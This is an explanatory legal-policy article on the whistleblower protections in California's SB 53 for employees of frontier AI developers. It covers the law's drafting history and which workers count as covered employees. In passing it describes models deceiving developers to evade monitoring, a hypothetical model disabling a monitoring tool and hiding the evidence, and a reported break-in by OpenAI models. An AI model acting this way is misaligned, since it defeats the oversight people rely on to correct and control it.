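# Whistleblower protections for AI company employees under California's SB 53

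## What is SB 53, and what did California law protect before it?

California Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) regulates the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence models, known as frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies that train such models must disclose how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, and they may not punish certain employees who report a danger or a breach of the law. It is the first US state law on frontier AI with protections written for employees.

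The people best placed to notice that a new model is dangerous usually work for the company building it, because they run the tests and often see the results long before anyone outside does. They can lose their jobs for speaking up. Employment in California is "at will" by default, which means that unless a contract sets a fixed term, an employer may dismiss a worker at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. Many laws forbid punishing an employee who reports a crime or a regulatory breach. But a company that releases a powerful model after barely testing it may have broken no law, in which case those protections do not help.

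A whistleblower law makes it unlawful to dismiss an employee for speaking up about certain subjects. It specifies who may speak, about what, to whom, and what the employer may not do in response. The protection applies only if the speaker, subject and recipient all qualify. If the statute lists only managers and government agencies as recipients, an engineer who takes a protected subject to a newspaper can still be dismissed for it under at-will employment. These laws usually prohibit employers from retaliating, for example by firing or demoting the employee, and from using a contract or company policy to stop employees from speaking.

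### The two chapters

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), as enacted, adds chapters to two California codes. The transparency chapter (Chapter 25.1 of the Business and Professions Code, from section 22757.10) sets safety-reporting duties for AI developers. The whistleblower chapter (Chapter 5.1 of the Labor Code, sections 1107 to 1107.2) protects employees who report. The act also sets out plans for a public computing cluster, which do not affect employees. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill as much narrower than its predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

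SB 53's whistleblower chapter protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report any violation of the transparency chapter, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Covered employees may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with the authority to look into the problem. The company may not retaliate against them or impose a rule or contract that prevents the report.

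Employees can report a company for breaching any duty in the transparency chapter, and without those reports the state would often have no way to learn of a breach.

### Which companies meet the thresholds

A frontier developer is a person, in practice a company, that has trained or begun to train a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The threshold is nearly five times the roughly 2.1 × 10^25 operations that the research group Epoch AI estimates were used to train GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. Operations used in later work on a model also count towards the total. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the original training run and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

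A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so an AI laboratory inside a large group counts the whole group's revenue. A software company that has never started a training run of the required size has no obligations under either chapter, whatever its revenue.

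It is hard to tell which companies are covered because SB 53 does not make developers register, and they seldom publish their compute figures. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reported that outside analysts put only a few models above the law's compute threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to follow soon. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), counted two publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large.

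That count is out of date by the end of 2026, and the companies' own documents suggest it was too low even when LawAI made it. In December 2025 Anthropic had already described itself as a frontier AI developer and published a Frontier Compliance Framework under the law. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, states that it complies with the California act. Only large frontier developers have to publish such a framework, so xAI seems to have classed itself as one, or at least to have prepared for that status. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May, states that it serves as the company's frontier AI framework under the act.

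The evidence for Google is more indirect. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a general safety policy, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, notes that Google does not appear to have issued a separate compliance document as Anthropic and OpenAI did. But in a July 2026 guide, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as companies governed by SB 53 and three similar laws. One of those laws, the EU's AI Act, has a compute threshold a tenth of California's, so the list does not prove that each company has crossed California's threshold, though it is consistent with the other evidence.

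Meta is the least certain case. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists it with the other four among companies that published or updated fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached. Epoch's preliminary figure for Meta's largest model of mid-2025, Llama 4 Behemoth, was 5.2 × 10^25, about half the law's threshold. But Epoch's figures are rough and run only to mid-2025. Its central guess for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was 1.5 × 10^26, with a range that extended below the threshold.

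It seems safe to treat OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as large frontier developers at the end of 2026, with Meta as a probable fifth. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says, however, that no current model meets the threshold, which it places several orders of magnitude above existing training runs, but that five to eight companies fall under the law anyway. Epoch's estimate of the training compute for xAI's Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 operations, rules out the claim about the threshold.

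The list may also change, because the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026) still treats which companies to cover as one of the choices California faces in putting the law into practice.

### The duties an employee might report a company for breaching

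Some of the duties fall on every frontier developer and some only on the large ones.

| Duty in the transparency chapter | Who owes it |
|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, the document on how the company manages catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers |
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | All frontier developers; large ones must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments |
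| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers |
| Send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Large frontier developers |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | All frontier developers; for large ones the ban extends to statements about following the framework |

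Summaries of the law get some of these details wrong. LawAI says the ban on false statements applies only to large developers, but its main part applies to every frontier developer, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. LawAI and METR both say the 24-hour reports go to the California Office of Emergency Services, but that office receives the 15-day reports. The 24-hour reports go to the appropriate authority for the incident, such as the police or a public safety agency. An employee checking whether the company has reported an emergency would need to know this difference.

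The framework requirement is probably the most useful of these duties for a whistleblower, because a large developer that departs from its own published framework now breaks the law. Its usefulness depends on what the company wrote. The California Legislature listed ten topics that a framework must address, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased models, and the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight, but it left the content to the developer. A company may even lower its standards if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. An employee could report a failure to publish the change, but the lower standard would not itself be a violation.

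Vague wording has a similar effect. The Future of Life Institute found that the companies' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. OpenAI, for example, makes a seemingly firm commitment not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it describes the finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold as a holistic judgment on all the available evidence. An employee who disagreed with that judgment would struggle to show that the company had broken its framework rather than judged badly.

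OpenAI keeps its older safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, separate from the frontier AI framework it uses to comply with SB 53. The Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond what the law requires. If OpenAI ignored a commitment that appears only there, it would not obviously violate its duty to follow its frontier AI framework. An employee might still have a case that the company had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, but that would be harder to prove than a broken rule.

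Large frontier developers that breach these duties face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause does not include smaller frontier developers, so one that concealed a critical safety incident would break the law without facing that fine. An employee who reported the concealment would still be protected, since protection depends on the violation rather than the penalty.

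### Section 1102.5 and its gap

California already had a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 leaves in place. It covers employees in every industry and every job. An employer may not retaliate against an employee for reporting a suspected violation of law to a government or law enforcement agency, to a superior, or to a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employer also may not adopt a policy that prevents such reports. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation, a standard that LawAI considers friendly to whistleblowers.

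The gap is in the subject matter. Section 1102.5 protects reports of suspected violations of law and does not protect reports of conduct that is dangerous but lawful. LawAI contrasts it with the law of New York, where an employee may also report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. (LawAI points to a further limit, that section 1102.5 leaves out contractors, on whom AI companies often rely for safety testing.)

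In most industries the gap is tolerable. Aviation and drug manufacturing, for example, have extensive safety rules, and a seriously dangerous practice will usually break one of them, which gives the employee a violation to report. Frontier AI had very few such rules before 2026. Companies wrote their own safety policies and could drop them at will.

In a hypothetical case from the spring of 2025, an engineer at a San Francisco laboratory tests a new model and finds that it can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The company's voluntary safety policy promises to hold back any model with that ability, but its executives release the model anyway because a competitor is about to launch. The engineer writes to the Attorney General, and a week later the company fires her for it. To win under section 1102.5, she would need reasonable cause to believe that the release broke a law.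 No California statute required the company to run the test, act on the result or follow its own policy. Her lawyer might argue that the broken promise was a deceptive business practice under consumer law, and a court might agree. Her protection would then depend on what the company had told its customers, far more than on the danger she reported.

If the same events happened in 2026 at a large frontier developer, and the promise were in its published framework, the release would violate the transparency chapter. The engineer could report that violation under section 1102.5 whatever her job, and SB 53 expressly preserves this right for employees outside the covered group. If she were a covered employee, she could also report the danger itself, even if the framework had allowed the release. A colleague on the sales team who saw the same test results would not have that option, and if the company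 had broken no rule, section 1102.5 would protect him no better than it protected her in 2025.

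## How were the whistleblower provisions written and narrowed?

Until September 2025, drafts of SB 53 would have protected any employee, including sales staff, who reported a catastrophic risk at a developer subject to the bill. Many contractors would have had the same protection. Amendments on 5 September, 24 days before Governor Newsom signed the bill, limited it to covered employees.

| Version | Who had protection | What they could report | Threshold of harm |
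|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Employees, contractors and advisers | Breaches of the bill; risks of critical harm | "Critical harm" |
| SB 53, 27 February 2025 | Employees and corporate officers; contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk | Critical risks; false or misleading statements about managing them | Over 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | As in February, plus freelancers, agency workers and board members who worked on the risk | Catastrophic risks; any violation of the transparency chapter | The same, with 100 cut to 50 after a hearing on 16 July |
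| SB 53, 2 September 2025 | Employees and contractors | As in July | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| SB 53, 5 September 2025, as signed | Covered employees only | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk; any violation of the transparency chapter | As on 2 September, but from a single incident |

### From SB 1047 to the first draft

SB 1047, also by Senator Scott Wiener, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Employees could have reported breaches of the bill to the Attorney General or the state's Labor Commissioner, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They could also have reported risks of critical harm, the bill's term for the disasters it aimed to prevent, according to *Proposed California AI Bill Contains Whistleblower Provisions*, by the whistleblower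 law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto. In his veto message, Newsom criticised the bill for singling out the most expensive models regardless of how people used them.

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025 with only a statement that the Legislature intended to legislate on frontier AI. The first working text, published on 27 February, contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for the public computing cluster, and had no transparency chapter. Employees could report a "critical risk" or false statements about how the developer managed one. The text already included much of the enacted whistleblower chapter, such as the anonymous internal channel and the rule that a company must justify punishing an employee once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment.

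The February draft covered contractors and unpaid advisers only if they worked on "the risk of critical harm from covered models", but it didn't define "critical harm" or "covered models". Both terms come from SB 1047, so the drafters seem to have copied the passage from that vetoed bill. If they did, SB 1047 had the same limit, and the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, overstated its coverage when it reported in December 2025 that the bill would have protected any contractor, adviser or board member.

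### The working group's advice

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley to advise on regulating frontier models. The group published its report on 17 June 2025.

In a passage of the report quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the group found that many whistleblower laws have the same gap as section 1102.5. They focus on violations of the law, and a company that ignores its own safety policy may not be breaking the law. The group therefore suggested that policymakers "may consider" protecting a broader range of reports, perhaps with a good-faith test like those used in cybersecurity.

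The San Francisco Public Press reports that the group recommended covering employees, contractors and third parties, because wider coverage would bring "stronger accountability benefits". The group's own wording was more tentative than a recommendation, at least on what people could report.

Since February, SB 53 had protected reports of dangers even when no law had been broken, so on that point the report supported a choice Wiener had already made. But the final law went against the group's advice on whom to protect.

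### The July expansion

On 8 July Wiener added the transparency chapter and the right to report any violation of it. The term "catastrophic risk" replaced "critical risk". At the hearing on 16 July he agreed to lower the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50.

This draft protected more people than any other version of SB 53. According to the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), the draft defined an employee as "a person who performs services for an employer". The definition included contractors, freelancers, agency workers, unpaid advisers and board members if they were "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing catastrophic risk". People on the payroll were covered whatever their role.

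A separate clause covered outside firms that supply safety services, such as companies that test models. It barred developers from using a contract or policy to stop these firms or their employees from reporting to the authorities, but it did not forbid retaliation. A testing company could have warned the Attorney General despite a confidentiality agreement, but the developer could then have stopped hiring it.

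In a letter that the committee reproduced, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups objected to the whistleblower provisions. They wanted more safeguards against abuse, which they said could damage a developer's trade secrets, intellectual property and reputation. They also objected to calling contractors employees, because this could confuse the legal status of those workers later. They proposed keeping contractors in the bill under a new term, "covered person", that would include both employees and contractors.

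The letter also described the July draft as already protecting only people involved with critical risk, and called even this group too large. That seems to be a misreading, since the condition did not apply to ordinary employees. Two months later, the Legislature added a very similar limit to ordinary employees' protections.

### The September amendments

The bill still protected "employees and contractors" on 2 September, according to an Assembly floor analysis (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025). Parts of that analysis repeat wording from older drafts, so it is weak evidence by itself. But the Public Press compared the drafts and also found that the coverage changed between 2 and 5 September.

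The drafters deleted the list of contractors and the clause on outside firms. They also replaced "employee" with "covered employee", meaning "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". In July, almost the same phrase had determined which contractors qualified, but with "involved with" instead of "responsible for". The new wording seems to require a closer connection to the work.

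Suppose a freelance red-teamer, a tester who attacks a model to find its weaknesses, discovers that it can help build a biological weapon. The July draft would have protected her if she told the Attorney General. The final law does not, unless a court finds that she is an employee. The July draft would also have protected a staff accountant who saw the same result, but the final law covers neither him nor a colleague on the sales team.

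Amendments also narrowed what people could report. The July text covered developer activities that posed a catastrophic risk, while the final text requires a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from such a risk. The July definition of catastrophic risk also included harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" and from a model that helped someone carry out a cyberattack. By 5 September, the harm had to come from a single incident, and a cyberattack counted only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. As LawAI points out, this excludes attacks directed by a person, however large.

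The amendments extended the chapter to more employers. The 2 September text applied only to developers with revenue above $500 million, but the final ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, so it also protects employees of small companies that train very large models.

Legislators had less than a week to study all this before the 11 September hearing of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee gave them a list of 13 ways the bill had narrowed since July. The list included the removal of contractors but not the new restriction on employees, which appeared only in the longer summary of the bill's provisions.

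Nobody raised either change at the hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Wiener covered the new revenue threshold, the penalties and the confidential reports to the state. He described the bill as letting "someone who's working at a AI lab" speak up about danger without fear of retribution, which fits the July draft better than the one before the committee. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, praised the whistleblower protections and said she believed they had been in the bill since the beginning. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1. The full Assembly passed it 45 to 7 the next day, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025).

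### Was the narrowing justified?

Two groups that had supported an early draft told the San Francisco Public Press they regretted the result. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, said the narrower scope threatened transparency in an industry with little regulation. She said the broadest definition of a whistleblower always best protects both the whistleblower and the people the technology affects. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, complained that the bill had shrunk to cover "only certain people that work in certain parts of an AI company". Both groups were still on the official lists of supporters in September, but the privacy committee warned that advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

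Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He argued that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies. Encode wanted to protect the public but also took seriously the companies' concerns about trade secrets and about whistleblowers dragging them into disputes "in public or in private".

Every draft of SB 53 protected only reports to public authorities or people at the company, not leaks to the press, which weakens the trade-secret concern. The final law also exempts whistleblower reports to the Attorney General from public-records requests. A report could still lead to an investigation, which would take up a company's time and money even if it had done nothing wrong. But the July draft already required the person reporting to have reasonable cause for their belief, so it did not protect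 baseless accusations.

LawAI offers a better argument for a limit, which is that employees responsible for safety can judge a risk best, so their reports should be better informed. This might justify leaving out accountants, but not contract red-teamers, who may know more about a model's dangers than most permanent staff. The July draft had already addressed LawAI's concern by limiting contractor coverage to those who worked on catastrophic risk.

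The trade groups went further and argued that AI needed no special whistleblower law. In a letter about the September text, they said existing laws drew a clear line at illegal conduct, while people could reasonably disagree about what counts as a "specific and substantial danger". The phrase is vague, and an employee who misjudges it could lose protection. But a law that protects only reports of illegal conduct would not close the gap the working group had identified.

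Under the final law, a covered employee can report a danger before anyone is hurt, and can report a violation of the transparency chapter that has harmed nobody. The Public Press overstates the law's limits when it says that, apart from predictions of a catastrophe, employees are protected only after a safety problem has caused injury or death. It relies on the definition of a critical safety incident, which helps determine which employees qualify but does not limit what they may report. The law also requires only reasonable cause to believe in the danger, so Rosenberg's complaint that a whistleblower must "demonstrably prove" the scale of a future disaster is too strong.

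### Who asked for the changes?

The public record does not show who proposed removing contractors or restricting the protection to covered employees. Adam Billen of Encode said at the September hearing that the last round of amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders, but he did not say who had asked for which changes.

The San Francisco Public Press tried to find out which people and organisations were involved in the late amendments. Just after the bill passed, Wiener said he could not recall the details of the amendments, and his office later declined to name those involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters that companies and groups had sent to other committees but withheld direct communications with Wiener and his staff, citing an exemption that permits but does not require withholding them. Wiener's staff acknowledged that he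 had spoken with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance".

Gandhi said companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm that protected insiders could do, so company pressure probably played a part in the new definition. His account does not show that any particular company or trade group wrote it. The trade groups' July letter suggests they wanted a milder change than the one the Legislature made.

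### OpenAI's request in August 2026

Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update SB 53. On 21 August 2026 OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it. The request came after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July without triggering any disclosure duty. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law.

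OpenAI's proposal, as Constantin describes it, would extend the law to models that a developer is still training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, to prevent models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

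These proposals concern developers' duties, but they would also affect whistleblower protections for employees. If the Legislature put the monitoring duty into the transparency chapter, an engineer who found that her company was not monitoring a model in training could report a violation without having to show that the model threatened a catastrophe. SB 53 would still not protect a contractor who found the same thing.

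## Which employees are protected?

Employees of frontier developers have two tiers of protection. Any employee may report a suspected violation of law, including SB 53, under section 1102.5. A covered employee may also report a catastrophic danger under section 1107.1, even if the company has broken no law.

Under section 1107.1(j), the general right to report violations covers breaches of both the whistleblower and transparency chapters. For example, an accountant could tell the Attorney General that the company had fired a safety researcher for making a report. Section 1102.5, reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), would protect the accountant whether or not reporting such things was part of the job.

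Covered employees also seem better protected when their evidence includes trade secrets. Section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against someone for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets, but the whistleblower chapter has no such exception. Suppose the accountant sends the Attorney General a model's internal test results to show that the company published a false summary of them. The company could argue that it fired him for disclosing a trade secret. It would have a harder time making that argument against a covered employee.

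### The definition, word by word

The California Legislature defined a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A critical safety incident is any of these four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), alters them or steals them, and this results in death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property.
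- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The transparency chapter has a separate version of this list, which determines what a company must report to the state. The whistleblower chapter's version is broader because it counts property damage from stolen or altered weights, whereas the transparency chapter counts only death or bodily injury. It also applies to any foundation model, even those below the compute threshold. If hackers stole a small model from a frontier developer and used it to empty bank accounts, the company would probably not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident, but the engineers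 responsible for preventing such thefts would still be covered employees.

A fall in the company's share price does not count as property damage. It is less clear whether stealing a model's weights counts as a loss of property. The transparency chapter defines property to include intangible property, but the whistleblower chapter does not define the word. A company could also argue that it has lost nothing if the thief only made a copy. If theft alone counts as a loss of property, almost everyone who guards a model's weights is covered.

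Because the definition refers to the "risk of" these incidents, an employee can qualify before one has happened. Deception by a model can count as an incident even if no one is injured.

"Assessing, managing, or addressing" are alternatives. Someone who only runs tests can qualify even if her manager decides what to do about the results.

Most of the uncertainty about who is covered comes from the phrase "responsible for." It could mean that the work is part of the employee's job, or that she is accountable for the outcome. The second meaning would protect only fairly senior people, but another part of the chapter is evidence against it. A covered employee may report to another covered employee "who has authority to investigate, discover, or correct" the problem. The Legislature would have had little need for that condition if every covered employee had such authority.

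### Narrow and broad readings

According to LawAI, a narrow reading of the definition might include only a company's safety team, or only the members of that team who work on catastrophic risks. A broad reading might include anyone with any responsibility for information security, which could be a substantial share of the staff. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered because the wording is broad.

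The two readings give different answers for some fairly ordinary jobs.

| Employee | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator who tests whether a model can help make a bioweapon | Covered | Covered |
| Security engineer who protects model weights | Not covered if only the safety team counts | Covered |
| Training researcher who notices a model deceiving its monitors | Not covered | Covered if her work includes dealing with such behaviour |
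| Policy writer who drafts the frontier AI framework | Doubtful | Covered |
| Recruiter | Not covered | Not covered |

The narrowest reading is hard to defend because it would exclude the security engineer. Theft of weights is on the list of critical safety incidents, and preventing it is usually the security team's job, so a court that excluded her would have to ignore part of the definition. An engineer who only maintains the office email system has a weaker case, although attackers could use a stolen email account to reach the weights.

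The training researcher's protection is less certain. Suppose she works on improving a model's coding ability and finds that it has been disabling a monitoring tool and hiding the evidence. She may have discovered a critical safety incident, but whether she is a covered employee depends on her responsibilities, not on what she has seen. Her case for being covered would be stronger if the company required all researchers to investigate or escalate such behaviour. If the company failed to report an actual incident to the state, she could report that failure under section 1102.5. But if the behaviour fell just short of an incident and the company had broken no other rule, she might have no statutory protection for reporting it.

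An employee who writes the company's frontier AI framework can argue that he is a covered employee. The transparency chapter describes the framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so someone who writes those protocols seems to be managing the risk. A colleague who lobbies legislators or writes the company's privacy policy could not make the same argument. A recruiter is outside the definition of a covered employee even if he hires for the safety team, because his own work doesn't involve assessing or reducing the risk.

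Either reading has some support in the act. The Legislature instructed courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours a broad group. But section 1107.1(j) refers to employees who are not covered, so the group must have a limit, and the late change from "involved with" to "responsible for" suggests that covered employees need a fairly close connection to the work. California courts start with the ordinary meaning of the words and may turn to a law's purpose and history if more than one reading is reasonable, as Justice Jenkins explained in *Brown v. City of Inglewood* (2025). The most natural reading is probably that employees qualify if their assigned work includes testing for, preventing or responding to one of the four events, whichever team they belong to.

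Some guidance for lawyers does not address which employees SB 53 protects. *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA*, from the California legal publisher CEB, describes an engineer who notices that an AI system could overload a regional power grid, and treats her as protected. She would be protected only if she worked for a frontier developer and was responsible for such risks. An engineer at the electricity company would have to rely on other laws.

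No court seems to have interpreted the phrase by early December 2026. The state's reporting page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, offered no guidance on it in August. The Department of Technology's yearly review of definitions does not cover this one. Starting in 2027, the Attorney General must summarize reports from covered employees each year, and these summaries might indicate how that office understands the term.

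Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI is unlikely to settle which employees SB 53 protects, because he lost his job in September 2025, before the law took effect. Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued in June 2026, alleging that the company had fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

In the meantime, companies have to decide for themselves which employees are covered, because they must notify those employees of their rights. They may do this with workplace posters and equivalent notices for new and remote staff, or with a written notice each year that every covered employee acknowledges. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, wrongly extends this duty to all employees. An employee who received a notice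 meant only for covered staff would have some evidence that the company considered her covered, but a notice sent to the whole workforce would be very weak evidence of that.

Employees outside the covered group may have another option if they report a danger that breaks no law. California's common law lets employees sue over a dismissal that violates public policy, as the Princeton researcher Sophie Luskin points out in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025). A dismissed employee could argue that SB 53 shows a public policy in favour of reporting catastrophic risks. The company would reply that the Legislature deliberately limited that protection to covered employees.

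### Contractors and outside evaluators

SB 53 leaves out contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). But a company can't turn an employee into a contractor just by calling her one. The whistleblower chapter is part of the Labor Code, and throughout that code anyone who works for pay is presumed to be an employee (*Labor Code section 2775*, Public.Law). To overcome this presumption, the company must meet the three conditions of the "ABC test" by proving that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its normal business, and usually works in an independent trade or business (*Section § 2775*, Legalfina).

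A freelance red-teamer who tests models for an AI laboratory might set her own hours and have several other clients. To treat her as a contractor, the laboratory would still have to show that testing its own models was outside its normal business. That would be difficult, especially if its published framework described such tests as a routine step before release. LawAI suggests that contractors could argue for employee status if they work full time for one company on long contracts. The presumption of employment may also help people with much looser ties.

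The test has more than 100 exceptions, including one for some contracts between businesses, according to CalChamber's *Independent Contractor*. A red-teamer who operates through her own company might fall under that exception. Courts would then use the older Borello test, which is based on several factors, chiefly how much control the hiring company has. The Borello test also applies to certain licensed professionals, including some physicians, according to the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions on AB 5*. It could therefore apply to a doctor hired by a laboratory to judge a model's medical advice.

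An evaluator who works for a testing firm is clearly an employee, but not of the developer. The definition of covered employee doesn't specify who the employer must be, so her lawyer could argue that she is "an employee responsible for assessing" the risk, and that the developer may not use its contract with her firm to stop her from reporting. The argument is probably too ambitious. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes third parties such as red-teamers and auditors as unprotected, and the Legislature had just deleted a clause written for such firms.

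Agency workers have somewhat better protection. Section 1102.5 also treats as an employer a "client employer", which is roughly a company that uses a labour contractor's workers in its normal business. An AI laboratory therefore may not retaliate against a worker from a staffing agency for reporting a violation of the transparency chapter. The whistleblower chapter has no similar provision for reports of dangers.

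Contractors can still report a critical safety incident through the state's online portal, which Cal OES says any member of the public may use confidentially. But if the company identified a true contractor as the source of a report, SB 53 would not prohibit it from ending that person's contract.

### Former employees, board members and relatives

If a company fires a covered employee for making a report, she can still sue after she has left. If she resigns before reporting, she may not be protected, even though her former employer can still sue her or withhold equity. The definition covers an employee who is responsible for managing the risk, and she no longer is. A similar problem could affect someone who reports a danger after moving from the safety team to product development.

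SB 53 forbids a developer to "enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. If she signs an exit agreement on her last day, she is still an employee, so a clause that stopped her from going to the Attorney General should be unlawful. But if she signs it a month later in return for a settlement, the company could argue that the ban no longer applies.

Section 1102.5 also helps former employees by barring a new employer from punishing them for having exercised their rights under that section in an earlier job. An engineer who reported a violation at one laboratory would be protected if the next one found out and dismissed her for it. The whistleblower chapter has no equivalent protection for someone who reported a danger that broke no law.

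Board members are probably outside both tiers unless they also work for the company. In *Brown*, the elected treasurer of Inglewood had accused the mayor of overpaying a contractor by about $77,000. She alleged that the city then cut her monthly salary from $8,000 to $1,404. She received regular pay with the usual employee tax deductions, but the California Supreme Court held that she was not an employee under section 1102.5.

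The court also quoted a legal dictionary's definition of "employee", which in corporate law includes an officer but not a director. It did not have to decide whether company directors are employees. But it found that the legislative history suggested the law was meant to protect "rank-and-file employees from supervisors and managers", according to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Elected Officials Are Not Whistleblowers Under Labor Code Section 1102.5*. Outside directors are not rank-and-file employees. A chief executive who sits on the board has a better claim, because she is also an officer.

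LawAI criticises SB 53 for leaving out relatives, since in the San Francisco Bay Area both members of a couple often work in AI. Section 1102.5 already fills part of this gap, because it forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee for a family member's report if the section protects that report. For example, a company could not lawfully fire a researcher's husband because she reported that it had broken its framework, but it probably could if she had reported only a danger that broke no law.

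### Employees outside California

Some frontier developers have staff far from California. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London. LawAI thinks the protections apply only to employees whose employment contracts are under California law. That would exclude a safety researcher in London with a contract under English law, even if she worked on a model that the company trained and released in California.

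The act does not specify where an employee must work or what law must govern the employment contract. It requires companies to notify covered employees who work remotely, but remote employees can live inside or outside California. An engineer who works in Oregon under a contract governed by California law and reports to a manager in San Francisco would have a reasonable argument for protection. The company might reply that California employment law does not cover her in Oregon. Until a court decides, employees outside the state cannot safely assume that either tier protects them.

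### Should more employees be covered?

Supporters of protecting only a small group of employees expect better-informed reports and fewer leaks of trade secrets. The argument about secrets is stronger here than under section 1102.5. The whistleblower chapter has no trade-secret exception, so every additional covered employee gains a right to give confidential technical material to the authorities. The Attorney General must strongly consider the risk to trade secrets before sending a report to other parts of government, but the company would still have to trust the state to keep the material secure.

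Luskin replies that the definition excludes many highly qualified people, including consultants, external auditors and employees whose work does not directly address these incidents. For example, a training researcher who catches a model hiding its behaviour may understand it better than anyone on the safety team. An executive assistant could also hear managers decide to ignore an alarming test result, and he would not need to know much about AI if the managers had described the danger themselves.

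The definition also gives companies some control over who is protected, because they decide what each employee is responsible for. A company could assign all catastrophic-risk work to a team of five and tell everyone else to leave it to them. It might do this for good reasons, such as keeping dangerous biological information secret, but hundreds of other researchers would then find it harder to show that they were covered.

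## What can an employee report?

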